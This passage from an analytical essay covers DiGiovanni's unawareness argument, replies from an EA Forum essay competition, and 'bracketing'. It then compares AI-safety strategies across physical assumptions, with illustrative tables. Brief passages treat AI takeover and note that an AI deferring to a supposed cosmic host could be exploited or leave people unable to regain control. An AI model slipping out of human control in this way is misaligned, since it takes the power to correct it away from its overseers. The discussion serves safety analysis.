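The argument rests on what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. We have never thought of some consequences of our actions, and we can describe others only vaguely. For instance, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers many futures that may differ enormously in value. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, therefore evaluates each act under all the plausible ways of filling in the details, and counts one act as better than another only if it is better under all of them.

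Suppose a safety project directly lowers the risk of an AI takeover by between 0 and 2 percentage points. It also makes AI more profitable, which speeds up competition and raises the risk by between 0 and 1 point. The net effect could be anything from a 2-point reduction to a 1-point increase. If the project were improved so that it was sure to lower the risk by another 0.1 points, it could still raise the risk by up to 0.9 points overall. The same improvement would guarantee a net reduction if the two original effects were known to cancel exactly.

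DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide us, because they don't depend on the sum of all consequences. But his argument applies especially to proposals that depend on unresolved physics. He lists possible interactions with other universes, along with superintelligence and space settlement, among the things we understand too poorly to judge by intuition. He also argues that leaving decisions to future decision-makers doesn't avoid the problem, since we would have to know that our way of helping them does more good than harm.

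### Acting on a best guess

A common reply, made by the philosopher William MacAskill among others, is that unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Discovering one new consequence also changes what we should expect of those still undiscovered. A reader objected that such a discovery is information, so we should simply update our estimates. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions, with no clear way to combine it.

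Many other replies come from *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an essay competition on the EA Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible. Michael Dickens argues in his entry that unawareness affects every decision. For example, people eat sandwiches even though they can't list every way that doing so might kill them. He places dice, geopolitics and the far future on one continuous scale of predictability. Forecasters make useful predictions about geopolitics without a complete list of possibilities, so he thinks we can also act on a best guess about the far future, even if that guess is much less reliable.

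DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is a matter of degree. But we understand how sandwiches affect the body and have eaten many safely, whereas altruists have repeatedly discovered reasons why an apparently good project was bad. Dickens shows that no sharp line separates predictable choices from unpredictable ones, but not that choices about distant civilisations are predictable.

Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* offers a way to look for the boundary. He starts with a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, so pressing it is plainly worse than leaving it alone. He then adds uncertainties and ways for the choice to backfire, one at a time, to see where the comparison becomes arbitrary. The third premise covers every pair of acts, so it is false if even one real choice comes before that point.

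Elliott Thornley, who won the competition, used randomisation to attack the argument. Suppose your credence in some claim ranges from below 1% to above 99%. You can take a bet that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, take a bet that saves 100 if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet is better than saving one life for certain at every credence in the range. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, you save 50 lives on average whatever the credence, so the coin toss is better than saving one life for certain by DiGiovanni's standard.

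The same reasoning counts against playing safe in the funder's table. Putting two sevenths of the budget into the bet and the rest into the plan that ignores the possibility yields 7.1 units either way, while playing safe yields 6. In general, if an act isn't best at any credence in the range, some random mixture of the other acts beats it at every credence.

In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report an objection to Thornley's argument from Jesse Clifton, one of the judges. Thornley would permit any act that is uniquely best on at least one probability function in the set. Working at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. So Thornley's argument rules out some poor options but doesn't settle which of the serious ones to choose.

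In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Toby Crisford gives a pragmatic reply: if DiGiovanni is right, we have no good reason to choose any act over another, so we may as well assume DiGiovanni is wrong. Crisford acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that we may have other kinds of reasons to act. If total consequences can't guide us, the case for acting on honesty or compassion instead seems stronger.

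The competition received 76 essays, but the judges withheld a prize of up to $50,000 because none had significantly changed their minds. This isn't strong evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and Clifton is his co-author.

### Setting aside effects we can't judge

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose "bracketing", which means ignoring the consequences we are clueless about and basing decisions on the rest. They illustrate it with a choice between two charities. A donation for malaria nets saves a child, which is worth 10 units. A donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants a sick child's wish, which is worth 1 unit. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 30% after the Make-A-Wish donation, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after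 the malaria donation, because saving lives might increase the population.

| | Malaria nets | Make-A-Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Value for the child saved from malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Value for the child who gets a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value for future generations | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

The totals don't show which donation is better. With bracketing, the donor leaves out future generations and chooses the nets, by 10 to 1.

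Magnus Vinding suggested using degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Here the midpoints are −22.5 and 6 and the half-widths are 37.5 and 0, which gives a preference of 0.76 for Make-A-Wish. Two reasonable ways of dealing with imprecision therefore recommend different donations.

Bracketing also comes in two versions, which can lead to different choices. In the bottom-up version, we leave out each individual for whom the better act is unclear, then add up the effects on everyone else. Suppose act A gives Ann 1 unit for certain, and 10 units to either Ben or Carl. Act B gives Ann nothing, and 20 units to whichever of the two men would get nothing under act A. If we have no idea which man would benefit from which act, bottom-up bracketing leaves out both men and chooses A for Ann's sake,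 even though B always produces 20 units in total and A produces only 11.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version, in which one looks for the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. It is clear for Ann, Ben and Carl together, so one chooses B. Both versions can still rank three options in a circle, so someone who follows either might make a series of trades that leaves her worse off than when she started. They avoid this by adding a rule for sequences of choices.

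In practice, bracketing favours helping people soon. Even if we know that human extinction would be bad, we may not know how to make it less likely. Research on new pathogens could prevent a pandemic or help someone start one, and reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence. The authors also suggest treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries. Someone who did this could bracket out every galaxy beyond our reach, which would remove the whole case for cooperating with unknown civilisations.

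The results depend on how one divides up the consequences. For example, malaria nets probably benefit some people in the far future and harm others. If those people count separately, we can't leave them out as a single group for whom the net effect is unclear, and we still don't know how the benefits and harms compare. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, is pessimistic that the best-motivated versions of the method will guide real choices.

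### Five acts under different assumptions

The table below applies these ideas to an ordinary approach to AI safety and four of the proposals that depend on physics or metaphysics. In the ordinary case column, there is one quantum world, the universe is too small to contain other civilisations, we live in base reality, and total value is finite. Each column to its right changes one of these assumptions.

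| Act | Ordinary case | Many worlds | Large universe | Simulation | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work to prevent AI takeover | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps less | Usually helps |
| Quantum coin for a major choice | Nothing or harms | May help | Nothing or harms | Nothing or harms | Nothing or harms |
| Public promise to reward simulated AIs | May help | May help | May help | May help | Unclear |
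| AI values open to compromise | Helps a little | May help more | May help more | May help more | Unclear |
| AI that follows cosmic norms | Nothing or harms | Helps or harms | Helps or harms | Helps or harms | Unclear |

Ordinary work is the only act that clearly helps in the ordinary case and keeps some benefit under the other assumptions. It helps less in a simulation that may end early, and if total value is infinite, measuring its benefit requires a rule that compares only the differences an act makes.

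Using a quantum coin to choose between two options is harmless only when the options are equally good. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the coin helps only someone who values each increase in a good outcome's branch weight less than the last. A large universe could have a similar effect if it contained exact copies of us whose coins landed differently, but it would have to be vastly bigger than one with a few alien civilisations.

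The promise may help even in a small universe, because an AI that takes over can't rule out that humans succeeded and are now simulating it. In an infinite world, the AI may have no definite credence to use in judging the promise.

An AI that is open to compromise is less likely to be spiteful towards people and other AIs on Earth, which is useful even if it has no distant partners to cooperate with. There could be more such partners if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct or the universe is large, and simulators might reward cooperation. However, the AI might agree to terms that humans would hate.

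**Following cosmic norms** has no benefit if there is no cosmic host, and an attacker could exploit an AI that believes in one. If a host exists, the result depends on what it wants and whether the AI understands those wants correctly.

### Changing the credences

Whether to toss the coin can depend on one's credence in many-worlds. For the government that is 60% confident that restraining AI is the safe policy, tossing the coin lowers the chance of survival by about ten percentage points if there is only one world. If many-worlds is true and value is the square root of the surviving weight, restraint scores 0.6 + 0.4 × √0.02 = 0.66, and the coin scores 0.71. With those values, the coin is worth tossing only if the government's credence in many-worlds is above about 63%. If value is linear in the surviving weight, the coin isn't worth tossing even at 100% credence.

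The next table extends the test to all five acts. The coin's values, in percentage points, are rounded from this calculation, and the other values are invented.

| Act | What has to be true | Value if true | Value if false | Average at 10% credence | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Nothing unusual | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Quantum coin | Many-worlds | 6 | −10 | −8.4 | −2 | 4.4 |
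| Promise to simulated AIs | The AI takes the offer seriously | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Values open to compromise | Distant partners respond | 30 | 2 | 4.8 | 16 | 27.2 |
| Cosmic norms | A friendly host that the AI understands | 100 | −20 | −8 | 40 | 88 |

Ordinary work, the promise and openness to compromise have a positive value at every credence, and would with any positive numbers in their rows. The coin and cosmic norms change from negative to positive as credence rises.

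The ranking is much less stable. Openness to compromise overtakes ordinary work at a credence of 29%, and following cosmic norms overtakes it at 25%. Those thresholds depend on invented payoffs. If a mistaken belief in a host led to a loss of 100 units instead of 20, an AI that follows cosmic norms would need a credence of 50% to break even and 55% to match ordinary work.

DiGiovanni would reject even the positive numbers for ordinary work. If safety research could speed up a dangerous race, its value might range from −5 to 25, and no credence about physics would make it reliably good. Bracketing, which here means leaving out the far future and distant galaxies, restores part of the case for this work. A takeover in the next 20 years could kill people alive today, so work that clearly lowers that risk is still worth doing. This defence requires evidence that a particular project lowers the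 risk, and the label "AI safety" isn't such evidence.

Most of these actions don't compete for the same resources, so a laboratory can spend nearly all its effort on ordinary work, train its AIs not to be spiteful, and toss a quantum coin when two options are exactly tied. But if it designs an AI to defer to a cosmic host and the AI is wrong about what the host wants, people may not be able to take back control.
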